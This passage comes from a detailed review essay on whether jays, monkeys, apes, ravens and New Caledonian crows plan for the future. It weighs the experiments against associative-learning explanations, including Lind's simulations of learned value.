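Suppose, for example, that the experimenter lets a jay fill up on peanuts and then offers it both peanuts and kibble to store. Just before returning the stored food, the experimenter lets the jay fill up on kibble. The jay wants kibble when it is storing food, but it will want peanuts when it digs up its stores. It should store kibble if it can act only on what it wants now, and peanuts if it can prepare for what it will want later.

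In the first trial, the jays stored less of the food they had just eaten, as they would if they were following their present appetite. They could not have known that they would soon be tired of the other food. In the second and third trials, they switched to storing the food they would want later. Cheke and Clayton reported in 2012 that Eurasian jays could do something similar for two separate occasions when they would want different foods. The review *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* calls these satiety studies clear evidence against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, but notes that critics dispute whether they show human-like foresight.

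According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, Suddendorf and Corballis argued that the scrub-jays studied by Correia and colleagues did not prefer to store the food that would become more desirable. This could be true even if the experiment found a difference, because it compared separate groups of birds, and one group can store more peanuts than another without storing more peanuts than kibble. Cheke and Clayton compared each bird with itself, so their study is less open to this objection.

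A more serious problem is that the scrub-jays switched only after they had recovered their food once. Under Amodio and colleagues' Mnemonic Association Hypothesis, a jay that digs up a peanut it badly wants remembers hiding it. That memory makes hiding peanuts more attractive, so the jay does it again next time without thinking about what it will want later. The simple learner could not connect hiding a peanut with recovering it several hours later, but a jay that remembers individual stores could.

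There is some evidence that jays learn from what they find when they recover their food. Clayton and colleagues report that scrub-jays stored less of a food if it was consistently spoiled or stolen by the time they returned for it. The experimenters spoiled the food by soaking it in detergent and bitter quinine. The delays were too long for ordinary punishment to explain the change, so Clayton and colleagues took it as evidence that the jays were looking ahead. Amodio and colleagues point out that if the jays remembered hiding the food, that would explain the change too.

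The jays in the breakfast experiment had no earlier recoveries to remember, so memory of recoveries cannot explain that result. The habit of spreading food can explain it, but not why jays would start storing a food they had just eaten too much of. Planning alone can therefore explain all the results, while a critic needs two separate mechanisms. This favours planning only modestly, because both mechanisms would be useful to a bird that lives off its stores, and Amodio and colleagues think they might well work together.

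A single experiment could rule out both. Over several days, a jay could learn that it always fills up on powdered kibble in the afternoon, in a room away from its storage trays. One morning, the experimenters would let it fill up on powdered peanuts and then, for the first time, give it whole peanuts and kibble to store. It would never have recovered either food, or found more of one than the other near the trays. If it stored mainly peanuts, that would be hard to explain unless it expected to want them later.

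Such an expectation need not include much detail about time. In *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)*, scrub-jays stored about as much food in a tray they would get back after 49 hours as in one they would get back after an hour. The researchers note that the birds may have valued the delays equally or may not have represented them at all. A jay with plenty to eat has little reason to prefer the earlier tray, so the result does not show that jays are unable to think about tomorrow, but it makes it risky to assume that a jay storing food has a particular morning in mind.

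### Monkeys and rats that will soon be thirsty

In 2006, Naqshbandi and Roberts had used thirst instead of a change of appetite. They took away the water bottle of an animal that was not thirsty and let it choose between a small and a large amount of food that would make it thirsty. If it chose the small amount, its water came back sooner. Squirrel monkeys had preferred the large amount before the experiment, but they switched to the small one once their choice affected when their water came back. Rats kept choosing the large amount.

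In one respect, this is a better test than the breakfast experiment. The monkeys gave up food they wanted in order to avoid a thirst that had not started, so it is hard to argue that a present need guided them. But the experimenters relieved a monkey's thirst sooner each time it chose the small amount. After many such rewards, it could have learned to take less food whenever the bottle was missing. The scrub-jays had no comparable chance to practise before the breakfast test.

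Paxton and Hampton (2009), in *Tests of planning and the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, looked for a similar ability in rhesus monkeys. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* lists rhesus monkeys and rats among the animals that appear to fail. They may still be able to foresee being thirsty but fail for other reasons. An animal in this kind of test has to turn down the larger of two portions in front of it, which many animals find hard, and it may not have worked out that the food makes it thirsty.

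These failures do little to protect the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, because one clear success in any species would refute it.

### Does it matter that jays are specialists?

Scrub-jays have an inborn urge to hide food, and natural selection has probably shaped where they hide it and what they hide. Veit and colleagues concede that the planning studies on the crow family rely on highly specialised natural behaviours, and that nobody knows how far the birds' planning abilities extend to other situations. A jay that stores food for the next morning might be unable to prepare for anything else.

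This would matter a great deal for the claim that jays have a general ability to plan, but it matters less for premise 3 of the argument from waiting, which requires only that the animal represent the later reward. A jay that expects a room to have no food tomorrow has a belief about tomorrow, even if it can form such beliefs only when storing food. The same could be true of a tayra hiding fruit.

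Experience also affects what jays do with their stores. Veit and colleagues describe how scrub-jays that have stolen from other birds will move food to a new place if a possible thief saw them hide it, while jays that have never stolen do not. This is hard to explain as a completely fixed routine, and it would make sense if the birds expected others to behave as they had. But natural selection could also have produced birds that start moving their food once they have stolen some, without thinking about what the watcher will do. Flexible behaviour is better evidence of foresight when evolution is unlikely to have supplied the rule needed to produce it.

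Shettleworth's proposed rule could easily have evolved, because a bird that spreads its food around loses less to thieves. The specialism objection is therefore strongest against the breakfast experiment, where a single inborn tendency would be enough to explain the result. It is weaker against the satiety studies, because the jays changed what they stored from one trial to the next.

So far, the jay experiments narrow the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis but do not refute it. By the second trial, the scrub-jays were storing a food they had just eaten their fill of, so it is hard to maintain that an animal's present wants always determine what it does for later. The jays may have learned to do this from one rewarding recovery of stored food, but their behaviour still served a want they did not have at the time.

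Defenders of the hypothesis can reply, as they do about hibernators, that an animal can meet a later need without anticipating it. Thom and Clayton (2015), in *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking*, explain that acting for a future need was supposed to be a sign of imagining the future, because picturing a future scene could make the animal feel some of the motivation it will have then. A jay that hides peanuts because doing so was rewarded last time does not contradict this version of the hypothesis.

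The breakfast experiment is a stronger challenge because the jays had no earlier success to learn from. Even the narrower version would be refuted if scrub-jays again stored nuts for the next morning when they had no appetite for them, in a test where evening out their supplies would lead them to the wrong room. That result would still be evidence only of a belief about the next morning, not of episodic foresight.

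## Apes and ravens that keep a tool for later

The jays' behaviour could come from an inborn tendency to spread food around. An animal is much less likely to have an inborn rule for what to do with a strip of metal or a bottle cap, so several researchers have tested apes and ravens with objects that become useful only later. These experiments resemble the spoon test, but the animal must first be taught what the object is for, so the main alternative explanation to foresight is a learned policy.

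### Bonobos and orangutans at a locked feeder

Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported in *Apes save tools for future use* (2006) that bonobos and orangutans could keep a suitable tool for an hour, and in some cases overnight. The researchers had first trained five apes of each species to get fruit out of an apparatus with a tool, according to Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead*.

Bräuer and Call (2015), in *Apes Produce Tools for Future Use*, describe a trial in which an ape had five minutes in a room with several tools and a locked apparatus. The experimenter then sent the ape to a waiting room and removed any tools it had left behind. An hour later, the ape could return to the first room, where the apparatus was now open. To get food from the apparatus, the ape had to pick the right tool, take it to the waiting room and bring it back.

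Live Science's *In the Tool Shed, Apes Plan Ahead* reports that two of the tools were suitable and six were not, so an ape that took one at random would have been right a quarter of the time. The apes came back with a suitable tool and got the food on about 30% of trials. An orangutan called Dokana succeeded on 15 of her 16 trials. If all ten apes had 16 trials, the other nine succeeded about 23% of the time. That is better than it looks next to the one-in-four figure, because an ape could also fail by taking nothing or by leaving its tool in the waiting room. Mulcahy and Call found that the apes as a group did better than chance.

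They then tested Dokana and a bonobo, Kuno, with a delay of 14 hours. Dokana took tools away on all 11 trials and brought the right one back on seven, and Kuno succeeded on eight of 12. In a third experiment, two bonobos and two orangutans needed a hook to reach a bottle of juice. They tended to take the hook even though they could not see the apparatus when they chose a tool. All these apes may have wanted the fruit or juice from the start, so the results don't count against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis.

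The fourth experiment tested whether the apes took the tool only because food tended to follow. Four new apes learned to use the hook, but in the test they were rewarded just for bringing it back and did not use it to get the food. Mulcahy and Call reasoned that if apes carry a tool only because a reward follows, these apes should have done as well as the others. Lind reports that they brought the right tool back only two times out of 16, and that two of the four never attempted the problem. Mulcahy and Call concluded that their results "represent a genuine case of future planning".

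The fourth experiment is weaker evidence than this suggests. These apes were rewarded only if they brought the hook back, and they hardly ever did, so they had very little chance to learn the connection. The experiment therefore can't show that repeated rewards would have failed to teach them. It does count against the simpler idea that training had made the hook attractive in itself, since these apes had also been trained with the hook and mostly left it behind. But they were not the animals from the earlier experiments, and the apes differed enormously in ability. A few new apes that succeeded on one trial in eight may just have been poor at the task. Testing Dokana in the same way would have been more informative.

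In 2009 the psychologists Roberts and Feeney raised a different objection, that an ape might take the right tool because it understands what the tool does, without expecting to use it an hour later. Similarly, a person might buy a good screwdriver at a jumble sale without having a particular job for it.

Bräuer and Call tried to answer this objection by giving apes wooden boards that they could make into sticks by biting, instead of ready-made tools. They were partly following up a report by Osvath and Karvonen about a male chimpanzee who often threw stones at zoo visitors. Before the visitors arrived, he broke pieces of cement off his enclosure and hid them under hay, apparently to stop the keepers from removing them.

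Bräuer and Call's apparatus had eight clear tubes, and pushing a grape out of a tube used up one stick. The apes had eight minutes with boards they could make into sticks while the tubes were blocked, and then either 120 or 50 seconds to get the grapes. Sometimes every tube held a grape, sometimes only one did, and sometimes eight grapes lay on a table where the apes could later reach them by hand. The 25 apes made sticks in advance mainly when all eight tubes held grapes. If they simply liked making sticks, they should have made about as many in each case.

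This is fairly good evidence that the apes were preparing for the task, but they didn't prepare very well. When they needed eight sticks, they made fewer than two in advance on average, then made more once the tubes were open. Cutting the time from 120 seconds to 50 did not lead them to prepare more. The baited apparatus was also in the room while they worked, so they may have been trying to get the food in front of them. Dokana had to keep her tool overnight with no food in sight, which seems closer to what people usually mean by planning.

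### Hoses for soup and metal for bananas

In 2008, Mathias and Helena Osvath of Lund University tested whether apes would give up food for a tool. They showed two chimpanzees and an orangutan how to suck fruit soup through a hose, according to Live Science's *Like Humans, Other Apes Plan Ahead*. The apes could then take either a piece of their favourite fruit or the hose, which they could use about an hour later. They took the hose more often. In another test, the Osvaths offered them a choice of unfamiliar objects, including one that would work like the hose and others such as a toy car and a teddy bear. The apes tended to choose the one that would work, and later used it correctly.

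The Osvaths thought the apes were probably imagining themselves using the new tool. This goes further than the evidence, since an ape could choose a new tube because it looks like the hose or because it can tell that soup would pass through it.

According to Bräuer and Call, the same study also showed that the apes valued several identical tools no more than one when one was enough for the task. This is harder to explain by learned value. The simple learner described earlier stores a value for taking a hose whenever it sees one, so it would want a second hose as much as the first, unless it had already learned that spare hoses bring no reward. An ape that knows what the hose is for has no use for a spare. The main weakness of the result is that it comes from only three apes.

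Apes have been less consistent when the object is a token they can trade with a person. Dufour and Sterck trained chimpanzees to exchange a particular object for food, then gave them a chance to collect such objects an hour before the next exchange. The chimpanzees did not collect them, although they succeeded when the object was a tool. Suddendorf and Corballis took this as a sign that great apes' foresight is surprisingly poor.

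Osvath and Persson (2013), in *Great apes can defer exchange*, repeated the test with two chimpanzees and two orangutans at a Swedish zoo. The apes took between five and 14 trials to learn to hand over a bent metal strip for a piece of banana. They then chose between the strip and three useless objects, and 15 minutes later a different person came to another spot and asked for the strip. Manda, a chimpanzee, chose the strip on nine of 13 trials and traded it every time. Naong, a male orangutan, chose it on 12 of 13 and traded it on 11. Dunja, a female orangutan, chose it on 11 of 14 but never traded it, because she went back to Naong each time and he took it.

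When the apes could instead collect objects freely from a room with nobody in it, Manda took the strip out on all 12 trials but traded it on only six. The other chimpanzee took it on seven of 12, which could have been chance, and traded it all seven times. In 2014, Bourjade and colleagues reported that bonobos and orangutans could plan in a token-exchange task but chimpanzees could not.

Osvath and Persson admit that their apes may have chosen the strip because it had so often brought food, and then traded it because they had learned to give it to anyone who asked. But they argue that learned value can't fully explain the behavior, since Dufour and Sterck's chimpanzees had been trained extensively with their object and still left it behind. This is a good point against the simplest learning explanation, which predicts that an animal will pick up whatever has been rewarded most.

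Bräuer and Call suggest that the chimpanzees may have failed because the objects had always been available at trading time during training. Chimpanzees that expected this to continue would have had no reason to collect any beforehand. If so, the failure isn't evidence that chimpanzees lack foresight. It is also hard to use as evidence against learning, because an animal can form a habit of picking up a token only when a trading partner is there.

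### Ravens with stones and bottle caps

Ravens don't habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, tested whether they could plan for both. If ravens could prepare for tasks unrelated to storing food, that would be better evidence of a general planning ability than the jays' food storing.

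The experimenters worked with five hand-raised adult ravens, four of which took part in each task. In the tool task, a raven learned that a stone of a certain size opened a box of food and that some other objects did not. The next day it saw the box with food inside but had no stone. The experimenters took the box away, and an hour later, in another place, they let the raven choose one object from a tray holding the stone and three useless objects. They brought the box back 15 minutes later.

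The token task was similar. The ravens had 35 training trials in which they swapped a bottle cap for food. In the test, someone who had never traded with them offered the tray, and the person who did trade appeared 15 minutes later at a place the ravens could not see from the tray. On each trial the ravens chose from three trays in a row, so they could collect up to three caps.

Kabadayi and Osvath then extended the delay to 17 hours. In two further tests, they also put a small piece of food on the tray. The ravens could eat it at once, but then they could not take the stone or cap, which they could use later to get larger, better food.

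| What was on the tray | Time until the object could be used | Chose the stone | Chose the bottle cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful object and three useless ones | 15 minutes | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| Useful object and three useless ones | 17 hours | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, plus a small reward | 15 minutes | 31 of 42 (74%) | 41 of 56 (73%) |
| The same, plus a small reward | No delay | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

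The ravens usually later used the item they had chosen. After the 17-hour delay, for example, they used the stone on 16 of 18 trials and traded the cap on 23 of 24. One female missed the later tool tests because she had invented a way to open the box without a stone.

When the tray held the small reward but neither the stone nor the cap, the ravens took the food every time, so they wanted it and gave it up only when something more useful was available.

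Kabadayi and Osvath gave two main reasons to think the ravens were planning. First, all the birds chose the useful object on their first trial in each task, and then used it in six of these eight trials. Second, most succeeded in their first task before they had experienced the delay, so they could not have learned during the test that choosing the stone or cap would lead to a reward later.

Their other argument was based on how often the ravens chose the stone or the cap over a small reward. If the object had just become valuable in itself, the ravens should have chosen it equally often whatever the delay. But they always chose it when they could use it straight away, and about three times in four when they had to wait 15 minutes. Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that the ravens valued the object for what it would bring them, and took into account how long they would have to wait.

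### Had the objects already become valuable?

The ravens' performance impressed many scientists. Markus Böckle told Scientific American, in *Nevermore, or Tomorrow?*, that it was the first clear evidence of a non-human animal planning beyond a specialised behaviour. But he also wondered how well the results would generalise from five hand-raised birds, which might be the "Albert Einsteins" of the raven world.

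Jonathan Redshaw and Alex Taylor had a more basic worry that the ravens might have chosen the stone because they had learned to associate it with very good food. Redshaw, Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf published a critique along these lines later in 2017. Hampton (2019), in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, likewise writes that the raven study "does not demonstrate planning in ravens", and asks for experiments that explicitly test other explanations.

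If the critics are right about what the ravens learned, their success on the first trial is much less impressive. It was their first trial with a delay, but they had already earned food with the cap 35 times. A learner with the settings from the fruit example starts by valuing every object at 1. After 35 rewarded exchanges, it values taking the cap at about 5.98. On the first test trial, it would choose the cap over three useless objects about 98% of the time, without predicting that anyone will come to trade.

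The long delay is also weak evidence that the animals think about the future. Lind points out that learned values last a long time, and that a raven trained to give caps to a person will not forget how by the next day. If a raven picks up a cap because caps have led to rewards before, its choice doesn't depend on whether the next exchange is in 15 minutes or 17 hours. He compares the tool task to a dog learning to tidy up by putting toys in a basket.

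An animal can also give up the small reward without foresight. Lind cites studies in which bluegill sunfish, shore crabs and great tits learned to pass up poor prey when better prey was plentiful. A raven may similarly pass up a small piece of food because it has come to value the stone more.

The best evidence from the ravens is the difference between their choices with and without a delay, but learning can explain this too. When there was a delay, a raven that took the stone from the tray got no food until the delay ended and it could use the stone again. Lind describes this as a reward for every second correct choice. With no delay, every correct choice led directly to food.

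Suppose the large reward is worth 6 to the same simple learner, the small one is worth 2 and the useless objects are worth nothing. If each unrewarded choice of the stone is followed by a rewarded one, the value of taking the stone rises and falls, and is about 3.33 whenever the learner comes to the tray. It then chooses the stone 73% of the time. If every choice of the stone brings food, the value climbs to 6 and the learner chooses the stone 97% of the time. These percentages are close to the ravens', partly by luck, since a different value for the small reward would have changed them. But they show that an animal can respond to a delay in this way without representing how long the delay is.

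The two tests are also hard to compare because the ravens took the no-delay test last, when they had the most practice. On each trial in that test, they walked past the box or the trader on their way to the tray, so they might have chosen the useful object because they had just been reminded what to do with it.

In their reply, *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly*, Osvath and Kabadayi (2018) maintain that the ravens were planning. Lind quotes their definition of flexible planning as "making decisions about futures outside one's current sensory scope", in areas where the animal has no inborn disposition to help it. The ravens seem to meet this definition, but a learner with only stored values may meet it too, since it can pick up a cap that leads to food it cannot currently see. If so, one can agree that ravens plan in this sense and still doubt premise 3 of the argument from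 waiting, that something in the animal represents the later reward.

Redshaw and Taylor's objection also suggests a better test. Once a raven has a stone, the experimenter could let it choose between a second stone and a small piece of food. The Osvaths ran a similar check with apes. The second stone would have the same history of reward as the first but would be of no further use. The token task could not be used this way, because the ravens could trade every cap they collected.

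Redshaw's other suggestion is to destroy the box while the raven watches. This would work much like outcome devaluation, since a raven that chooses the stone to open the box should lose interest in the stone at once. Researchers later tried to meet the objection with a different experiment, on New Caledonian crows.

### Lind's simulated apes and ravens

Lind tested how much of this the simple learner could reproduce. He turned the published procedures of two studies, Mulcahy and Call's on apes and Kabadayi and Osvath's on ravens, into sequences of situations and actions. In the ape study, for example, the learner sees the tube, takes it, sees the apparatus, uses the tube and gets food. If it takes a useless object instead, it gets no food.

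Lind then put 500 simulated subjects through the training and tests of each study, with about as many trials as the real animals had. His simulated apes had at least 11 training trials with the tube and five with the hook. The simulated ravens had at least eight with the stone and 35 with the cap. Because Kabadayi and Osvath did not say exactly how much experience the ravens had with the useless objects, Lind assumed five unrewarded encounters.

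Every subject initially valued all actions at 1. The learning rate, exploration parameter and main reward were the same as in the fruit example. The small reward for ravens had a value of 2, and each action other than doing nothing carried a penalty of 0.1. Lind represented each minute of delay as one step in which the learner experienced only its background surroundings.

The simulated animals chose the useful object more often than chance, as the real ones had. The simulated ravens also did better than the simulated apes. Lind attributes this difference to training, because the ravens had more practice in some tasks and, unlike the apes, had learned before the tests that the other objects were useless. Higher scores for ravens may therefore reflect better preparation by the experimenters rather than a better ability to plan.

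The simulation also reproduced several changes from one experiment to the next. The apes' scores rose over the first two experiments, which used the tube, and fell in the third, when they needed the hook. The ravens chose the useful object less often when the small reward was on the tray and they had to wait, but almost always chose it when there was no wait.

Lind repeated the simulations without stimulus values, so the learner could learn only from immediate rewards. This version failed completely. Taking a stone from a tray brings no food, so the learner did not learn to prefer it to the useless objects. When the tray also held a small reward, the learner chose that reward more and more often. Ruling out only this kind of learning therefore does not rule out associative learning in general.

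### Where the simulation fits badly

The worst mismatch is with Mulcahy and Call's fourth experiment, where the simulated apes brought the hook back much more often than the real ones. Lind notes that a larger penalty for carrying the hook would narrow the gap. He also suggests that the connection between the hook and the reward was unclear to the apes, since they got the food long after picking up the hook and didn't use the hook to reach it.

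That account reasonably explains why the apes didn't learn to bring the hook during the experiment, but not why they left it behind at the start. According to Lind's model, the other apes chose the tube and hook because training had given these tools a high value. The apes in the fourth experiment had also been trained. Raising the model's penalty for carrying a tool after seeing the result would make the model fit, but the same penalty should then apply to the apes in the earlier experiments, who also had to carry their tools. Still, the result comes from very few apes, and Lind is right that it is hard to interpret.

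In the tool task, the real ravens chose the stone more often than the simulated ones. Lind suggests that the ravens did better because they had grown up among people and were used to handling objects and taking part in experiments, whereas his simulated subjects started with no knowledge. This is plausible, but it would be just as true if the ravens had been planning. In the cap task, the simulation was close to the real results overall, but when the birds had to choose between a cap and immediate food, the rate of choosing the cap fell less in the simulation than it did among the real ravens.

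Lind compares his curves with the real animals' average scores, but Dokana succeeded nearly every time while most apes usually failed. Since every simulated subject had the same settings, the simulation doesn't explain why one orangutan did so much better than the rest. Giving each ape different settings might explain the difference, but one would then need an independent way to find out Dokana's settings.

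The simulated apes also had an easier task than the real ones. They could take a tool, use it, take a useless object or do nothing, and if they took the right tool, they could use it after the delay. A real ape had to carry the tool into the waiting room, keep it there for an hour or a night, and remember to pick it up when the door opened. Lind reasonably assumes that the animals already had everyday skills such as moving between rooms, but remembering to bring the tool back seems to be a large part of what made the apes' behaviour look like planning. A learner might keep hold of the tool because it values it highly, but the simulation doesn't test this.

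Lind says his model does not currently cover experiments on food-storing specialists, such as the scrub-jays that stored a food they had just eaten their fill of. Storing and eating involve different motivational states, which the model leaves out, so his results do not apply directly to the jays.

### What the match can show

The match supports Lind's cautious conclusion that associative learning could fully account for the results of the two studies. Stockholm University announced his paper under a much bolder title, *Great apes and ravens plan without thinking*.

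Only a result that a planner would not produce would support the claim that the animals were not thinking ahead. If ravens kept choosing the stone after watching someone smash the box, that would be good evidence that they choose stones out of habit. Lind's learner would keep choosing the stone, because nothing in its memory connects the stone with the state of the box.

Lind simulated only two studies, and the animals mostly succeeded in both. A model of learning also has to explain why animals fail. Dufour and Sterck's chimpanzees left behind an object that had brought them food many times, though a learner guided only by the object's value should have taken it. Perhaps a simulation that included the trading partner's presence would fail in the same way. Until someone tries it, the chimpanzees' failure is a problem for the claim that learned value explains all the results.

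Osvath and Persson describe studies in which capuchins and Tonkean macaques failed at delayed exchange, and long-tailed macaques carried a tool for later use only after experimenters trained them extensively. Monkeys can learn by association, so if the task required nothing more, it is not obvious why apes and ravens should find it so much easier. Lind thinks that differences between species could come from how much they explore, what they are motivated to do and what they pay attention to. The long-tailed macaques' success after training fits this explanation quite well, but it is also what one would expect if apes can work out a tool's use, while monkeys have to learn it step by step.

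The ape evidence is therefore somewhat better than the raven evidence, even though the ravens had higher scores. Kabadayi and Osvath's results are about what a well-trained learner would produce, so they do little to support premise 3. The apes in the Osvaths' study placed no extra value on a second hose, and the apes in Mulcahy and Call's fourth experiment mostly ignored a hook they had learned to use but would not need. Both results suggest that the apes' choices depended on what the tool was for, not just on how often food had followed it. This is a reason to take seriously the explanation that the apes had a belief about the later task, and to repeat the experiments with more animals, since one study had three apes and the other had four.

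## Crows that choose a tool for a task seen earlier

A raven may take a stone from a tray because the stone is the only thing there that has ever brought it food. Experimenters can avoid this problem by offering several tools that have all brought the animal food before, and varying which one it will need. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, did this with a species that makes stick tools in the wild to pull grubs out of wood. The team included people from both sides of the dispute. Nicola Clayton had worked on the jays, and Thomas Suddendorf and Alex Taylor had criticised the raven study. The team registered its plan for the experiment before running it.

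### A tube, a platform and a dispenser

The crows first learned to get food from three devices, each of which worked with only one tool. They used a stick to push or pull meat out of a clear tube. They dropped a stone onto a platform, which collapsed and released the food. The third device, a dispenser, gave out food by remote control when a crow dropped a hook-shaped stick into a slot.

The crows then learned how a trial would go. A crow looked at the tube with meat inside for one minute, then moved next door, where it could no longer see the tube. Five minutes later, the experimenters let it take one of five objects: a stick, a hook, a stone, a ball or a very small piece of apple. After another ten minutes, the door opened and the crow could take its tool back to the tube. Crows much prefer meat to apple, so the best choice was the stick. On every other trial, the apple was in the tube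 and the meat was among the five objects, so the best choice was to eat the meat immediately.

In the test, the crow saw the platform or the dispenser instead of the tube. It needed the stone for the platform and the hook for the dispenser. It had five trials with each, in alternation, and had not been through the delayed sequence with either before the test.

A crow that stores a single value for each object would do badly. It had received the most rewards for using the stick in its training with the tube, so it should keep taking the stick and get no meat. If it came to value the stone most, it would choose correctly on five of the ten trials. To do much better, it has to base its choice on something that changes from trial to trial.

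### What the four crows chose

Nine crows started the training. Three never learned well enough which tool worked on which device, and two more failed the training with the tube. The other four took the test.

| Crow | Correct in tube training | Correct after seeing the platform | Correct after seeing the dispenser | Test total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune | 17 of 20 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
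| Triton | 18 of 21 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 7 of 10 |
| Uranus | 19 of 25 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 7 of 10 |
| Saturn | 19 of 23 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 10 |

A crow picking at random from the five objects would be right 20% of the time. Neptune, Triton and Uranus did better than that, and their scores would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.001 for each), but Saturn's score could easily be due to chance (p = 0.429). The crows never took the ball or the apple, so the researchers also ran the analysis as if there had been only three options. The same three birds still did better than chance.

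The full list of choices that Boeckle and colleagues published is more mixed. In 30 test trials, the three successful crows never took the stick, although in training they had usually taken it when the tube held meat. This is the best result in the study, because a crow that stored a single value for each object would have kept taking the stick.

But if the crows had ruled out the stick, a crow choosing at random between the stone and the hook would get at least seven out of ten right 17% of the time. Uranus took the stone on eight of her ten trials, including three on which she needed the hook. If we shuffled her choices at random, both hooks would fall on dispenser trials 22% of the time. The same calculation gives 26% for Triton and 2% for Neptune. Across all four birds, 12 of the 15 hook choices came after the crow had seen the dispenser, which would happen by chance only about 0.4% of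 the time. As a group, the crows probably distinguished between the two devices, but the evidence that each of the three successful crows did so is weaker than the published p values suggest.

The fixed order of the trials is a further problem. Neptune's first nine choices alternated between stone and hook, starting with the stone, as they would have if she had simply avoided the tool she used last. Boeckle and colleagues correctly point out that a crow could not succeed by taking whatever had most recently brought it food. But the opposite habit would have worked very well, and the training trials had also alternated, between the stick and the meat. Without Neptune, the chance of a group result at least as good rises to about 6%, so the strength of the group result depends quite a lot on why she alternated. Mixing up the order of the trials would have avoided this problem.

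### Would a learned rule pass?

Even if the crows were responding to the device they had seen, they may not have been thinking about the future. They could have learned a more complicated rule than "stones are good", such as "after the platform, take a stone; after the dispenser, take a hook".

The crows had practised choosing the right tool for each device before the test, so they had plenty of opportunity to learn which one to choose. They had also taken part in earlier experiments, including *Decision-making flexibility in New Caledonian crows, young children and adult humans*, in which crows chose between two tools with a device in front of them. The new part of the test was having to choose a tool five minutes after the device had gone out of sight.

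The simple learner described earlier could pass if it remembered the device. Suppose the matching tool is worth 6 when the device is in view, and half as much, 3, when the learner saw the device five minutes ago. Suppose too that training with the tube has made the stick worth 2 whatever the learner has just seen, and that the other three objects are worth nothing. With an exploration parameter of 1, the learner takes the right tool with probability e³/(e³ + e² + 3), or about 66%. Without the memory, it takes the right tool only 9% of the time and the stick 65% of the time.

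The four crows chose correctly on 26 of 40 trials (65%). The learner's result is close to this, but the match means little because the learner's values are invented. The learner would also take the stick on about a quarter of the trials, which the successful crows never did. Still, it passes the test without representing anything that will happen when the door opens.

Boeckle and colleagues accept that they "cannot completely rule out" associative learning, but they think it unlikely for two reasons. First, the crows learned the delayed sequence with a different device from those in the test. This counts against the crows having learned a rule during that training, but they could have learned a rule about stones and platforms earlier. Second, the gaps of five and ten minutes would make it hard to learn the right choice during the test. But a crow that already knew the rule would only need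 to remember which device it had seen.

For the same reason, success on the first trial is good evidence of planning only if no rule the animal has already learned gives the right answer. Six of the crows' eight first choices, one for each bird with each device, were correct, and the researchers found no sign of improvement during the test. If the crows were choosing among three tools, they would get at least six right by luck about 2% of the time, so they probably knew what to do when the test began. But a rule they had learned in earlier training would also work on the first trial.

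A crow could also pass the test by remembering that there is a platform with meat in the other compartment, wanting the meat, and taking the stone that will release it. This is more flexible than following a fixed rule, but it is still what Hoerl and McCormack call temporal updating, because the crow only needs an accurate picture of how things are now. The results also don't count against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, because the crow presumably wants meat throughout the trial.

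De Mahy, Esteve and Santariello (2021) criticized the experiment in *New test, old problems*. Their title suggests they thought the new design still had the problems of the earlier ones. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2021) replied in *New Caledonian crows' planning behaviour*, apparently arguing that the critics had underestimated the task by ignoring key aspects of the thinking it requires.

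The crow has to notice which device is there, remember it, ignore a tool that has recently been very useful, and still have the right tool ten minutes later. This is demanding, but a crow with a good memory and a conditional rule could do it, so the difficulty of the task does not show how the crows solved it. The reply also describes New Caledonian crows as excellent candidates for testing the conservative criteria for mental time travel, which implies that the crows have not yet met those criteria.

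An inborn rule is a less likely explanation. Veit and colleagues count the experiment as a pass on the spoon test, with the same caveat about specialised behaviour that they apply to the jay studies. The caveat seems only partly right here. Wild New Caledonian crows use sticks as tools, but nobody has seen them use stones. The crows in this experiment didn't use the hook as a hook, since they only had to drop it into a slot. They may have evolved to be good at learning about tools, but they must have learned which tool works a remote-controlled dispenser.

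### Using one tool to fetch another

Eight of the nine crows had already taken part in a study of whether crows can keep track of several hidden steps, *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* (Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues, 2019). The researchers used a wooden screen to divide a problem into compartments, so that a crow could see only one stage at a time. In one problem, the crow started with a short stick. One compartment held a tube containing a stone, another a tube containing a second stick, and a third a platform baited with meat. The crow had to use its stick to get the stone, then drop the stone onto the platform. In the reverse problem, it started with a stone and had to fetch a stick to get meat out of a tube.

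Eleven crows tried the stick problem first. Four got at least 16 of 20 trials right with few errors, and another four reached that standard within 43 trials. When the same birds tried the reverse problem, only four reached the standard, the slowest after 46 trials.

A crow might have solved these problems by carrying its tool around and looking into each compartment before deciding. To rule this out, the researchers in 2018 counted a trial as wrong if the crow inspected a device while holding a tool but did not use the tool on it. Saturn, who later failed the planning test, got 20 out of 20 on the stick problem under this rule.

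The crows could still have succeeded by always fetching the kind of tool they did not already have. The second experiment included trials on which this rule would fail. On these trials, the crow started with a stone it could use straight away on the baited platform, while the other two devices held useless sticks. Three of the eight crows learned to handle these trials mixed with the earlier ones within 60 trials, and a fourth did so after 69.

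A crow would also pass this experiment by following a more complicated rule: if the tool fits the baited device, use it to get the food, and otherwise fetch the other kind of tool. The crows had good reason to learn the first part, since dropping a stone onto a baited platform had often brought them food.

In the third experiment, both tool-holding devices contained the same kind of tool, but only one device would work with what the crow was carrying. The three crows tested got 18, 17 and 16 of 20 right when they started with a stick. They could do this knowing only that sticks go into tubes and stones go onto platforms. That knowledge should have helped just as much when they started with a stone, but only one of the three reached the standard within 60 trials. Gruber and colleagues suggest that carrying a stone may take more of a crow's attention, and that crows may find it harder to start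 planning from a stone. The difficulty with stones is therefore not clear evidence for either planning or rules.

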